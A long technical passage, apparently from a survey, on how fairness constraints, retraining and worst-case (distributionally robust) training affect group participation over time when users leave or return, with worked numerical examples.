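| Common cutoff | 11.5% | 30.6% | 8,700 | 3,270 |
| Equal loss | 20% | 20% | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Equal loss stops the drift because the average error rate then stays the same whatever the groups' shares, so the company has no reason to change the model when the shares change. But B's error rate can't go below 20 percent, so the company can equalize the rates only by moving A's cutoff about 14 points from its best value, which doubles A's errors. B ends up with half of all users, but no more users than it would have with separate cutoffs.

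Decisions can also change the data within each group, and Zhang and colleagues consider two ways this might happen. People whom the model often gets wrong may leave, so the rest of their group becomes less like them, or they may try to change their scores. In both cases, the gap in shares widens faster than it would with fixed data, as long as the data change slowly compared with the shares.

Simulations with bell-shaped score distributions gave similar results. Under equal loss, the groups' shares of users stayed in proportion to their arrivals. Under the other three constraints, one group usually came to dominate, and a small change in arrivals could produce a very different final population. Even a group that supplied three quarters of the newcomers could shrink to a small minority if the other group was easier to classify, because the company could then lower its average error by favouring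 the other group.

These simulations assumed that the company knew the score distributions. When it had to learn them from the remaining users, the disparity grew further because the shrinking group supplied too few examples. Zhang and colleagues also tracked changes in group shares using the Adult census records, with groups defined by sex, race or nationality. The records do not cover people leaving a service, so the researchers simulated departures with the retention equation.

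### Matching the constraint to the reason people leave

Equal loss preserves representation only if errors drive people away equally in both groups. In the earlier example of a perfectly accurate lender, 70 percent of applicants are qualified in group A and 40 percent in group B. Equal numbers arrive from each group, and A is already slightly larger. Under statistical parity, the lender makes the fewest errors by approving 70 percent of each group, so it mistakenly approves 30 percent of B's applicants.

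| Constraint | If errors drive people away | If rejections drive people away |
|---|---|---|
| Equal loss (no errors; rejects 30% of A and 60% of B) | Nobody leaves | A ends up twice as large as B |
| Statistical parity (errors on none of A and 30% of B; rejects 30% of both) | B's share tends to zero | Both groups end up the same size |

Each constraint works for only one of the two causes of departure. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, equal opportunity preserved representation better when false positives drove people away. For example, a borrower who is wrongly approved and then defaults may well regret the loan. When qualified people reacted to wrongful rejections and unqualified people to wrongful approvals, none of the four constraints worked.

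*Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) makes the same point about platforms that match people with each other. A common fairness rule on these platforms gives each user exposure in proportion to merit, which is roughly how likely other users are to want a match with them. This rule helps retention only if it happens to give popular and less popular users the exposure each group needs to stay.

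If a company knows the equation for how its users react, it can use Zhang and colleagues' procedure, described earlier, to find the decisions whose steady states come closest to the arrivals ratio. The resulting constraint may look nothing like a standard one. Suppose that a fraction α_k of group k's potential newcomers join, and that this fraction depends on the decisions as well. Representation is then preserved when

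$$\frac{\alpha_A}{1-\nu_A} = \frac{\alpha_B}{1-\nu_B} .$$

Equal retention alone is no longer enough.

In another example from Zhang and colleagues, the update is N_k(t+1) = c_k N_k(t)² + b_k, where the decision determines c_k. A user's chance of staying is c_k N_k, so it rises with group size, as it might on a social network. Preserving representation requires b_A c_A = b_B c_B. If 2,000 people join A each round, 1,000 join B, and c is 0.0001 for both, the groups settle at about 2,764 and 1,127 users, a ratio of 2.45 to one instead of two to one. To restore the ratio, the company would have to deliberately treat the larger group worse by halving c for A.

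The procedure depends on starting with an accurate equation for how users react. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a company doesn't always know this, and leave estimating it from real data to future work. Jin and colleagues raise the same objection to several later methods, which need a complete causal model of how the data change. According to Valdrighi and colleagues, reinforcement learning methods for long-run fairness have relied either on known dynamics or on random exploration, which for a lender would mean making some loan decisions at random. Even with the right equation, the constraint it produces covers only steady states, and Zhang and colleagues' simulations violated fairness in the early rounds.

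### Fairness mechanisms that stop retraining from settling

A model can also stop being fair as soon as people react to it. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) covers several papers on this problem. In an example from Jin and colleagues, two groups have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each person's score equals their probability of being qualified. A cutoff of 0.5 is 75 percent accurate for both groups. People then raise their scores, by 0.1 in group A and 0.05 in group B, without becoming more qualified. With the same cutoff, accuracy falls to 74 percent for A and 74.75 percent for B.

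The company could reapply its fairness mechanism after every such change. In the AAAI 2026 version of their paper, Jin and colleagues examine whether repeated retraining then reaches a steady state. They first show that ordinary retraining can settle at a polarized steady state. Their proof consists of two constructed examples, the one where group B disappears and the one where people adjust their features, so they show that polarization can happen but not how often.

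The paper then examines two common fairness mechanisms. One adds a penalty for the variance of the groups' losses. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by θ. Everyone in group A has input 1 and correct output −1, and everyone in group B has input 2 and correct output 1. The squared losses are (1 + θ)² and (1 − 2θ)². They are equal at θ = 0, where both are 1, and at θ = 2, where both are 9. The penalty is zero at both points and positive in between, so it adds a hump to the training loss. With a penalty strength of 0.6, the penalized loss has a curvature of −0.4 at θ = 1.

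The standard convergence theorems require positive curvature everywhere, so they no longer apply, but retraining can still converge. It would in this example, because the data and group shares never change and every round would produce the same model. The evidence of failure comes from a separate simulation of estimating a mean with changing group shares, where the variance penalty kept the model from settling.

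The other mechanism is worst-case training, which gives more weight to the worse-served group. Suppose the data equal +1 in group A and −1 in group B, and A's share of users is (1 + θ)/2, so a model that favours A attracts more of A. When A has 40 percent of users, the company raises A's weight to 60 percent, and training gives θ = 0.2. A's share then rises to 60 percent and B becomes the worse-served group, so the company gives B a weight of 60 percent. Training now gives θ = −0.2, and the model alternates between the two values forever.

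The oscillation in this example comes from overreacting to the previous round's losses, so it doesn't show that worst-case training itself is unstable. The company bases the weights on the previous model's losses, but strict worst-case training chooses the model and the least favourable weights together. It would pick θ = 0 in the first round, because both groups then have a risk of 1 and no reweighting can raise the loss. The shares would become even and stay that way.

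### What the replacements guarantee

Jin and colleagues propose three mechanisms that keep the training loss well behaved. Each has a strength, ρ:

- a penalty on each group's squared risk, ρ Σ s_k R_k²;
- a penalty on each person's squared loss, which doesn't require knowing anyone's group;
- new group weights, proportional to s_k(1 + ρR_k), where R_k is the group's risk in the previous round.

Squaring makes high losses count for more, and unlike the variance penalty, it never favours a model that is equally bad for everyone. The reweighting method also reacts to the previous round, but less abruptly. In the oscillation example with ρ = 1, it moves θ from −0.2 to −0.004 in one round.

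By the main theorem, retraining converges to a unique steady state if users don't react too strongly. The condition has the same form as the one for ordinary retraining, ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, but with a larger number in place of β. For the reweighting method, that number is (1 + ρℓ)β, where ℓ is the highest possible loss. With squared loss, ρ = 1 and losses of up to 4, ε must be below one sixth. The limit for ordinary retraining is one half, or one third in the 2026 paper's stricter version. So the guarantee covers fewer cases as the company puts more weight on fairness. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the reweighting method converges in the oscillation example even though ε is 1.

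Convergence alone does not make the steady state fair. For the group penalty with two groups, Jin and colleagues prove two theorems about the gap in risk at the steady state, neither of which guarantees equal risks. The first shows that increasing ρ never widens the gap if the larger group always has the lower risk and a wider gap in risk always leads to a wider gap in shares. The second drops these assumptions but covers only small values of ρ. It shows that the gap shrinks by an amount proportional to s_A s_B. This product is 0.25 when the groups are equal and about 0.01 when B has 1 percent of users, so, other things being equal, the penalty reduces the gap by about 25 times less when B has nearly gone.

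In a simulated mean-estimation task with 10,000 data points, all three mechanisms narrowed the gap in loss between the groups but raised the overall loss. On a set of credit records, with simulated reactions, the individual penalty cut the gap by roughly a third, while the gap stayed at about 0.047 under the group penalty and the reweighting method, however strong they were. The theory doesn't cover neural networks, but Jin and colleagues included an experiment with a small network and handwritten digits in an earlier version of the paper. The mechanisms made the network fairer, though two of the three failed to settle at the highest strength.

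Stability may be easier to achieve than these conditions suggest. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove that "no-regret" learning algorithms reach a stable state however the population responds, provided the company can choose at random among several models. No-regret algorithms are a large class whose average loss ends up close to that of the best single model in hindsight. But Farina and Perdomo prove only stability, and a stable state can still be polarized.

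### A lender that satisfies its constraint too early

Per-round fairness constraints can also fail when decisions change people's circumstances. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026), summarizing work by Liu and colleagues, reports that repeatedly enforcing statistical parity or equal opportunity can widen the differences between groups, and sometimes does worse than maximizing profit alone.

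*Simulating Eutopia* combines this effect with changes in who applies. Its simulated lender serves 12,000 men and 12,000 women whose starting wealth is based on the Adult records. Borrowers who repay become wealthier, and a group applies more often if it is wealthier or has had more loans approved recently. The lender learns by trial and error and accounts for how its decisions affect future applications. The table gives averages over ten runs.

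| What the lender maximizes | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth gain divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.5 | 1,181 | 4.7 |
| Profit, minus a penalty for unequal approval of creditworthy applicants | 7.4 | 1,087 | 4.0 |
| Profit, minus a penalty for unequal wealth | 4.9 | 47 | 1.05 |
| Profit, plus a bonus for the poorer group's wealth | 1.3 | 3,082 | 0.10 |

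The approval penalty barely changed the outcome. The lender soon approved creditworthy men and women at almost the same rate, and after that the penalty had no effect and the lender maximized profit. But men started out wealthier and so applied more often, and by the end they had filed four times as many applications and received four times as many loans per person. Approval rates stayed equal throughout, but fewer women applied over time, and the proportion of women who received a loan in a given period peaked at 5 to 7 percent and then fell to 1.8 percent.

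A wealth penalty keeps working because the lender can't satisfy it while the gap is growing. But measuring outcomes instead of decisions was not enough by itself. The bonus for the poorer group's wealth was also based on outcomes, yet under it women's wealth grew ten times as much as men's, and the final gap was the largest in the table. The learning method also mattered. A standard learner, which ignored how its decisions affected applications, ended up approving almost everyone under most of the objectives, and men's wealth then grew about ten times as much as women's.

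This simulation assumes that borrowers who default lose nothing, which favours generous lending. In Liu and colleagues' model, a default lowers the borrower's credit score. A risky loan in the simulation can cost the lender money but can never leave the borrower worse off, so the wealth penalty might work less well where defaults do borrowers lasting harm. *Simulating Eutopia* presents the simulator as a tool for comparing methods, not as a guide to fair lending.

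## Disparities before the steady state

Chen and colleagues define asymptotically fair participation as a condition on a limit, so a company can satisfy it after any finite period of bad service. How much that period harms a group depends partly on how quickly the users who left come back.

### Participation lost during a recovery

Suppose group B starts with a density of 0.4, and the company then releases a model that never gets a B user's request wrong. Under the stay-or-return rule, nobody leaves any more, and each absent person returns with probability r per round. The absent fraction of the group shrinks by a factor of 1 − r each round. Adding it up over all rounds gives the lost participation:

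$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\bigl(1-d_B(t)\bigr)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}0.6\,(1-r)^t=\frac{0.6}{r} .$$

Members of the group miss an average of 12 rounds each if r is 0.05, and 60 if r is 0.01. The 40 percent who were active from the start miss none, so the others miss an average of 20 rounds in the first case and 100 in the second. Density reaches 99 percent after 80 rounds in the first case and 408 in the second. If the company retrains every week, that is about a year and a half and nearly eight years. Both recoveries are asymptotically fair. They would still be asymptotically fair if the company had left the density at 0.4 for another 100 rounds before fixing the model, although members would have missed an average of 60 more rounds each.

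Chen and colleagues propose fixing this weakness with a running loss, meaning a loss counted in every round, but leave this to future work. One of their simulations shows what can happen when only the final densities count. They added many minority users in round 50, and their planning method, which accounted for this in advance, made the model favour the minority less in earlier rounds. They present this as an advantage of planning ahead, but the minority users already there got a less favourable model because other people were going to join later.

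Scoring only the last round can still produce good results in earlier rounds. In the same artificial task without the extra users, the planning method had better densities than the alternatives in every round, as measured by the logarithmic score described earlier.

Zhang and colleagues found early unfairness in simulations where the two groups had equal arrivals and decisions affected both how many users stayed and how many newcomers joined. In each round, they picked decisions at random from a small set whose steady states were fair to within a tolerance. The early rounds were unfair even when this tolerance was small.

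Two groups can approach the same size at different speeds. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, consider joining a service each round. Half of the people from A join, and 90 percent of A's users stay from one round to the next. Everyone from B joins, but only 80 percent of B's users stay. Both groups settle at 5,000 users, so the steady state is fair. But if the service launches with no users, A has 500 users and B has 1,000 after one round. After five rounds, A has 2,048 and B has 3,362, and after twenty rounds A still makes up only 47 percent of users.

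### Auditing only the people who stayed

An auditor who arrives late may find no trace of the damage. Take the earlier example in which the model permanently misclassifies 20 percent of group B, with q = 0.1 and r = 0.05. B's density is then about 0.81, but the misclassified people who are active at any moment make up only 0.0105 of the group. The error rate among active users is therefore

$$\frac{0.0105}{0.8105}\approx 1.3\% ,$$

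compared with 20 percent among all prospective users.

Most of the evidence disappears within one round. If everyone in B is active at launch, the auditor measures an error rate of 20 percent in round 0, 2.4 percent in round 1 and 1.4 percent in round 2, although the model never changes. Comparing groups doesn't help much. If the model also permanently misclassifies 10 percent of group A, the measured gap falls from 10 percentage points to about 0.7.

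How misleading the audit is depends on who gets the errors:

| | The same 20% of the group always misclassified | Random errors on 20% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Participation density | 81% | 22% |
| Error rate among active users | 1.3% | 20% |
| Error rate among people who have just returned | 100% | 20% |
| Error rate if everyone took part | 20% | 20% |

When errors are random, the active users are a fair sample and the measured error rate is correct, but most of the group is missing. Concentrated errors make the measured rate wrong, while the density shows no sign of a problem. The third row suggests a better test, which is to examine users' first requests after a long absence. In the first column, everyone the model serves correctly is already active and never leaves, so the only people who return are those it always gets wrong. A company that ran this test would find the problem even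 if its overall figures looked excellent. Real errors are rarely so concentrated, but if errors drove users away, those who return should still have more errors than the rest.

### When early rounds decide the outcome

In the recovery example, a bad start delays the steady state but doesn't change it. When the company retrains on its own users, a few early rounds can determine whether the system reaches a steady state, and which one.

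Take the mean-estimation example again, with data equal to +1 in group A and −1 in group B, 1,000 arrivals per group and a retention rate of exp(−2R). Here the even split is stable, with about 1,157 users in each group. Suppose a faulty update sets the model to θ = 1, which is perfect for A and very bad for B, and the company notices after a few rounds and returns to average-loss training.

| Length of the fault | Users in A | Users in B | Share of B | What happens next |
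|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rounds | 4,157 | 1,000 | 19% | B's share is back to 46% within 20 rounds and returns to half |
| 4 rounds | 5,157 | 1,000 | 16% | B's share keeps falling towards zero |

The two cases fall on either side of a tipping point, which is at roughly 5,000 users in A when B has about 1,000. An auditor who compared them right after the fault would see shares of 19 and 16 percent and have little reason to expect opposite outcomes.

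The first model can matter just as much even when it has no fault. If a newly launched service meets Zhang and colleagues' monotonicity condition, the group with the higher retention rate in the first round keeps gaining a larger share of the users.

*Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2024) models lending as a Markov chain, in which a person's chance of moving from one credit score to another depends only on their current score, their group and a fixed lending rule. If people can eventually get from any score to any other and don't move between scores in a fixed cycle, each group's distribution of scores converges to a single steady state, wherever it starts.

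This holds because nobody's chances depend on how many other people have each score. A fixed speech recognizer that makes random errors under the stay-or-return rule behaves the same way. A recognizer that the company retrains on its active users behaves differently, because each person's chance of an error depends on who else is using it.

### Subsidies and lasting changes

Rateike and colleagues distinguish two kinds of intervention in a system with a single steady state. A one-time subsidy that raises people's credit scores changes the path to the steady state but not the steady state itself. Changing the rules that move people between scores can change the steady state. For example, a lender could change whom it approves or what it advises rejected applicants to do, and a government could regulate the cost of credit.

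Simulations tested two interventions, using real credit-score data for the starting point and assumed reactions to lending decisions. The first was a one-time change in the third step, under a lending rule designed to be fair in the long run. It brought two of three simulated populations closer to fairness, and one of these satisfied the fairness criterion from step 7 onward. In the third population, the same kind of intervention increased unfairness and lengthened the path to the steady state. All three populations still reached the same steady state as they would have without the change. When the lender instead began advising rejected applicants on how to improve their scores, the steady state changed, and the approval rate among people likely to repay rose from about 81 to 94 percent.

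Rateike and colleagues conclude that a lender can combine a rule that is fair in the long run with subsidies that make the early rounds fairer. Whoever funds the subsidies then bears the cost, and the results for the third population show that a poorly targeted subsidy can do harm.

The same distinction applies to a voice assistant that makes random errors on 20 percent of group B's requests, when B's density is 22 percent. Suppose a free offer raises that density to 60 percent once, without improving the model. Ten rounds later, the density is back below 25 percent, and the offer has added less than 1.7 rounds of participation per member. Halving the error rate would permanently raise the density to 36 percent, and after about 19 rounds it would have added more participation than the offer.

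A one-time subsidy can have a lasting effect if the system has a tipping point. After the four-round fault in the previous example, bringing back 200 B users in time for the first normal retraining would move the system toward an even split. The longer the fault lasts, the more users the company must bring back. After 20 rounds, it would need to bring back more than 14,000 at once.

### Equal in each round, unequal over time

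Two groups can have identical error rates in every round but very different error rates over all rounds combined. Suppose the recognizer makes errors on 20 percent of both groups' requests for ten rounds, and on 5 percent for the next ten. Groups A and B each have 1,000 active users in the first ten rounds. In the next ten, A has 9,000 and B still has 1,000. Over all twenty rounds, A's users get errors on 6.5 percent of their requests and B's on 12.5 percent, because a much larger share of B's requests came in the first ten rounds.

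Equal treatment also does not make up for earlier harm. The two recoveries above could describe two groups on the same service, both starting at a density of 0.4, with r = 0.05 for one and r = 0.01 for the other. The model makes no errors for either group in any round, but the group with r = 0.01 loses five times as much participation as the other.

Rateike and colleagues raise a further problem that affects individuals more than groups. When a lender updates its rule, two people with the same record may get different decisions because one applied a month later, even if every version of the rule satisfies the same fairness criterion. A fixed rule avoids this, but it only works while people's reactions stay the same.

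### Ways to score the rounds in between

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways of sending 80,000 vaccines to two countries. In the first, country A gets 20,000 in each of the first two months and country B gets 20,000 in each of the next two. In the second, both get 10,000 each month for four months. Each country ends up with 40,000 either way, but under the first plan, country B waits two months for its first vaccines.

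Their definitions differ in when someone checks how the recipients are doing:

- **Long-term fairness** counts only the situation at the end, so both plans are equally fair.
- **Periodic fairness** adds checks at regular intervals, such as every quarter.
- **Anytime fairness** checks after every decision.
- **Bounded fairness** checks whenever a chosen event occurs, such as the delivery of another million vaccines.

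Someone then has to combine the checks into one score, for example by taking the average or the worst moment. The score also depends on whether unfairness in one direction can cancel unfairness in the other. Alamdari and colleagues measure a recipient's unfairness at each moment as the difference from the average, and add up these differences over time. If the measure is each month's shipment, B is 10,000 below average in the first two months and 10,000 above in the last two, so the sum is zero even though B had to wait. If it is the running total of vaccines received, B is behind by 10,000, 20,000, 10,000 and 0, so the sum is −40,000, which reflects the wait.

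The table applies several possible scores to the two recoveries from a density of 0.4.

| Score | r = 0.05 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Density in the long run | 1 | 1 |
| Density in round 100 | 0.996 | 0.78 |
| Lowest density in any round | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Rounds with a density below 0.9 | 35 | 179 |
| Total lost participation per member | 12 | 60 |
| The same total, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per round | 10.1 | 30.2 |

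The lowest density is the same in both columns because it occurs at the start, before the company can act. A score based on the lowest density would therefore give the company no reason to speed up the recovery.

Chen and colleagues propose adding a penalty in every round to the objective of their planning method. Someone has to decide how much the intermediate rounds count, because the theory of user retention doesn't determine the right weight. Suppose one plan gives group B a density of 0.1 for 80 rounds and 0.9 for the last 20, while another gives it 0.6 throughout. Scoring only the last round favours the first plan. If the company adds the average density over all 100 rounds to that score, with a weight of w, the second plan scores higher once w is above about 0.88.

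With a discount factor of 0.99, each round counts 1 percent less than the one before. The first 100 rounds carry 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, of the total weight. Early harm therefore counts, but all the rounds after 500 together carry only 0.7 percent, so a plan that let a group disappear at that point would score almost as well as one that kept it. Chen and colleagues use a discounted sum of this kind in their theoretical analysis, but not in their definition of fairness.

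A limit on cumulative disparity, measured as total lost participation, can be impossible to meet. The slower recovery above would break a limit of 20 rounds per member, even though the model makes no errors. With no time limit, any density that settles below 1 eventually breaks every such limit, since a group at 99 percent loses another round per member every 100 rounds. A usable limit therefore has to cover a fixed period.

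A cumulative measure can still show disparities that the steady-state gap misses. In one simulation based on COMPAS, a set of criminal records, Rateike and colleagues compared how often people who merited a favourable decision received one in two racial groups, and allowed a gap of at most 0.01. The steady state met this limit, with a gap of 0.0089. Over 200 steps, however, the gaps added up to 3.3, or about 0.017 per step. The steady-state gap alone would have produced just over half of that total.

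Periodic checks take less work than checking every round, but a company could behave badly between them. Participation is harder to disguise than accuracy, because a single faulty update may leave no errors in the next round but can reduce participation for dozens of rounds. Anytime fairness, which applies at every step, removes the gap between checks and can still allow a company to make a profit. In Alamdari and colleagues' lending simulation, the bank lost points at every step for any difference in the number of loans the groups had received so far, and all the learning methods tested still reached the required 10 percent profit margin. However, the pool of applicants was fixed, so nobody could give up and leave.

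Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is not always enough to compute a score based on history, for example when the score depends on a total that can grow without limit. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving past treatment less weight as time passes, which keeps the amount of stored information bounded however long the system runs.

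A fading memory reverses ordinary discounting by giving the oldest rounds the least weight. With a factor of 0.99, the first 100 rounds carry about 27 percent of the weight in an evaluation at round 200, and their share keeps shrinking after that. This weighting is practical for steering a system, but it gradually discounts the harm to people who suffered at the beginning.

### Benefit per opportunity to take part

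People may also be absent for reasons unrelated to the model. *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) considers federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. Phones typically take part only while they are charging and connected to Wi-Fi. In the usage records that the study relies on, 213 of 1,000 devices were available less than 5 percent of the time.

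Behfar and Mortier divide each device's total benefit, u_k(T), by its availability, π_k, the fraction of rounds in which it could take part:

$$\tilde u_k(T)=\frac{u_k(T)}{\pi_k} .$$

*Cumulative utility parity* means that these normalized totals are about equal. To approach parity, the server selects rarely available devices more often when they are online and gives extra weight to devices that have missed many rounds.

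In a test with 100 simulated devices and 50 rounds of training on small photographs, the spread of the normalized totals (standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.28, compared with 0.42 and 0.64 for two earlier methods. Average accuracy was 80 percent, compared with 68 and 60. The spread fell further, to 0.19, when the researchers credited absent devices with an estimated benefit based on their last known models. Accuracy and the choice of devices were the same in both versions, so this further drop seems to come from the change in how benefits were counted. The early rounds were also uneven in a 20-round run, where the variance of the normalized totals rose from close to zero in round 2 to a peak of 0.26 in round 5, and was 0.11 at the end.

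Dividing by availability is reasonable if a phone is offline because its owner is out for the day, but a mistake if the model drove the owner away. Suppose random errors affect 10 percent of group A's requests and 20 percent of group B's. With q = 0.1 and r = 0.05, the groups' densities are 36 and 22 percent. Per prospective user and round, A gets 0.32 correct responses and B gets 0.17, or 46 percent fewer. Dividing by density turns these figures into 0.9 and 0.8, a difference of 11 percent. The adjusted figures leave out most of the harm the company caused because they treat the users' departure as given. Behfar and Mortier's theory assumes that availability has a fixed average, so it doesn't cover users who leave because of errors.

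### The case for a temporary disparity

Insisting on fairness in every round can be costly. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* calculates the *price of fairness*, the fraction of profit that a lender gives up in the worst case to bring two groups' average credit scores within a chosen distance of each other. If the lender has only one round to meet a strict requirement, it may have to give up nearly all its profit, even if the groups' scores are almost identical at the start.

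Over many rounds, the profit a lender gives up to reduce the gap between groups can fall to almost nothing. The lender lends to borrowers whose scores it expects to rise, including some on whom it loses money at first. As these borrowers become more reliable, the gap narrows and the loans become profitable. In a simulation with a million people and 100 steps, this policy reduced the gap and earned more than three alternatives, one of which forced the expected gap to zero at every step.

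The theorems hold only if failures are very rare among the borrowers the lender might select, or if the lender gives each person many attempts before updating their score. The permitted gap must also be large enough to allow for people in whom the lender never invests, and the lender must be able to absorb the early losses. Even then, the theorems apply only to fairness at the end.

Nobody leaves in this model, and the lender bears the early losses, whereas on a service that people can quit, the badly served group bears them. To see when that might be worthwhile for the group, suppose B now gets random errors on 5 percent of its requests. With q = 0.1 and r = 0.05, its density is 53 percent. The company proposes to let B's error rate rise to 50 percent for 50 rounds while it builds a new system that will make no errors.

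B's density drops to about 10 percent during the wait and then slowly recovers. B's total participation doesn't catch up with what it would have been under the old model until about round 131, or about round 193 if the new system still gets 2 percent of requests wrong. This break-even point comes slightly earlier if users return more slowly. It falls at round 120 if r is 0.01 and the new system is perfect, because even the old model's 5 percent error rate then keeps more than four fifths of the group away. People who stop needing a voice assistant before the break-even point lose out on average, and later users benefit.

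Rateike and colleagues accept that prioritising long-term goals may help overcome historical disparities, but warn against neglecting people who need help now. If those people change their behaviour in response, the dynamics the plan assumes may no longer hold. A round can also last years. Data on reoffending typically cover two years, students graduate three to six years after admission, and loans can run for 30 years. Fifty two-year rounds would take a century, compared with about a year for fifty rounds of weekly retraining.

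The break-even calculation also assumes that B can recover once service improves. In the example with the faulty update, if the company planned the disparity for three rounds but let it run for four, B would never break even under average-loss training, because its share would keep falling.

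## Training each model for the worst-served users

A company that wants to protect a badly served group often doesn't know who belongs to it. A speech service, for example, rarely asks users about their accents. *Worst-case training* doesn't require that information. The company considers many reweightings of its data and chooses the model whose highest average loss under any of them is lowest. If one of those reweightings puts all the weight on group B, a low worst-case loss guarantees a low risk for B. Hashimoto and colleagues propose this method to pursue their Rawlsian goal without group labels.

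### How far to reweight the data

Let P be the distribution of the active users' data, and Q a reweighted version of it. The *chi-squared divergence* measures how far the weights are from 1, on average:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}-1\right)^{2}\right].$$

The ratio dQ/dP is the weight that Q gives to an example. The *chi-squared ball* of radius r contains every Q whose divergence from P is at most r. The worst-case risk of a model θ is its highest average loss over the ball:

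$$R_{\text{wc}}(\theta;r)=\max_{Q:\,D(Q\|P)\le r}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta)] .$$

With a radius of zero, this is just average-loss training.

Suppose a group's share s is at most one half. Reweighting the data to match this group gives each example a weight between 0 and 1/s, so each weight differs from 1 by at most 1/s − 1. The divergence is therefore at most (1/s − 1)². A ball with this radius contains the group's distribution, so the worst-case risk is at least as high as the group's risk. The same ball also contains the distribution of every larger group.

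For s = 0.2, the highest weight is 5 and the radius is (5 − 1)² = 16. This is larger than necessary. If the group's data don't overlap with anyone else's, its examples get a weight of 5 and all others get 0, so the divergence is

$$0.2\times 4^2+0.8\times 1^2=4 .$$

In general, a radius of 1/s − 1 is enough for a group with share s of the users, so a radius of 16 covers every group with at least 1/17 of the users, or about 5.9 percent. The formula exceeds 1/s − 1 by more as the group gets smaller. For a group with a 1 percent share, it gives a radius of 9,801, although 99 is enough.

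### Ignoring small losses

The company doesn't have to search through all these reweightings. Hashimoto and colleagues use an equivalent form of the worst-case risk, its *dual*, which adds only one number, a threshold η:

$$R_{\text{wc}}(\theta;r)=\min_{\eta}\left\{C\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[(\ell(\theta)-\eta)_+^2\bigr]}+\eta\right\}.$$

The subscript + means negative values count as zero. A loss below η therefore adds nothing, and a loss above η adds the square of the excess. If η is 1, a loss of 0.5 adds nothing, a loss of 1.5 adds 0.25, and a loss of 2.5 adds 2.25.

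It takes only one line to see why this protects a group with share s. For any η,

$$R_k\le \eta+\mathbb{E}_k[(\ell-\eta)_+]\le \eta+\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_k[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]}\le \eta+\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]}{s}} ,$$

where E_k is the average over group k. The last step holds because the group supplies a fraction s of the data, so its average can be at most 1/s times the overall average. This gives C = 1/√s, or √5 for a group with a 20 percent share.

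Hashimoto and colleagues' formula is C = √(2(1/s_min − 1)² + 1), where s_min is the smallest share the company wants to protect. For s_min = 0.2, this is √33. However, the factor of 2 belongs to a version of the divergence that includes a factor of one half. The paper's own definition omits that half, so the constant should be √17. The larger constant still gives a valid but looser bound.

| Choice for s_min = 0.2 | Radius | C | Smallest share covered |
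|---|---|---|---|
| Just enough | 4 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 20% |
| Paper's radius, with the matching constant | 16 | √17 ≈ 4.12 | 5.9% |
| Paper's printed constant | 32 | √33 ≈ 5.74 | 3.0% |

Because every η gives a valid bound, the company can fix η, minimize the average of (ℓ − η)₊², and then try other values. This takes only a small change to ordinary training code. Hashimoto and colleagues preferred the chi-squared ball because it is easy to optimize and did better in their tests than balls based on similar divergences.

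The median example illustrates the effect, this time with only 10 percent of the data in one group. Average-loss training places the model almost exactly on the majority's data point, while worst-case training places it close to the midpoint between the groups.

### From one round to every round

The bound covers a group only while its share is at least s_min. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore prove that, under a certain condition, the share can't fall below that level. If a group starts above s_min, its actual risk is no higher than the worst-case risk. If the worst-case risk is low enough, the group keeps enough users to stay above s_min, and the same argument applies in the next round.

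The condition on the group's risk is

$$R_k\le \nu^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{(1-\nu_{\max})\,b_k}{s_{\min}\sum_j b_j}\right),$$

where ν_max is an upper limit on every group's retention rate. It is easier to read in terms of departures:

$$1-\nu(R_k)\ \le\ (1-\nu_{\max})\cdot\frac{b_k/\sum_j b_j}{s_{\min}} .$$

Suppose half of all newcomers belong to group B, s_min is 0.2, and no group keeps more than 90 percent of its users. B's departure rate can then be up to 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times the lowest possible rate of 10 percent, which is 25 percent. If each group's departure rate equals its error rate, B's error rate must also stay at or below 25 percent.

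With 1,000 arrivals per group, the service in this example can have at most 20,000 users. If B has 4,000 of them and loses a quarter, the 1,000 newcomers replace those who left. A falls from 16,000 users to 15,400 even at the highest retention rate, so B's share rises from 20 percent to 20.6 percent.

The theorem also assumes that B's share of arrivals is above s_min and that the total number of users starts within the limit set by arrivals and ν_max. It doesn't assume that a fair steady state exists, whereas the eigenvalue test for average-loss training can only show whether an existing steady state is stable.

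Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is hard to verify. The company can calculate the worst-case risk from unlabeled data, but it needs to know the retention function and each group's arrivals. Even the best possible model may have a worst-case risk above the limit. The limit is also stricter when some users are very loyal. If the highest retention rate is 99 percent instead of 90, B's error rate can be at most 2.5 percent.

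Worst-case training can still save a group that average-loss training would lose. In the earlier example of a four-round fault, A had 5,157 users and B had 1,000, and B's share kept falling after the company returned to average-loss training. Worst-case training with a radius of 16 would instead set θ to 0, which gives both groups a risk of 1 and a retention rate of 13.5 percent. B's share would rise from 16 to 40 percent in the first round and to 48 percent in the second. But the service would shrink from 6,157 users to about 2,830 in the first round, mostly because the new model is much worse for A.

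### Worst-case training in simulation

Hashimoto and colleagues repeated their simulated classification task with worst-case training. They assumed a minimum group share of 0.2, which gave a threshold of η = 0.95. Under average-loss training, one group's accuracy had collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs, but worst-case training kept it at about 80 percent. Results were similar for other assumed minimum shares below one half.

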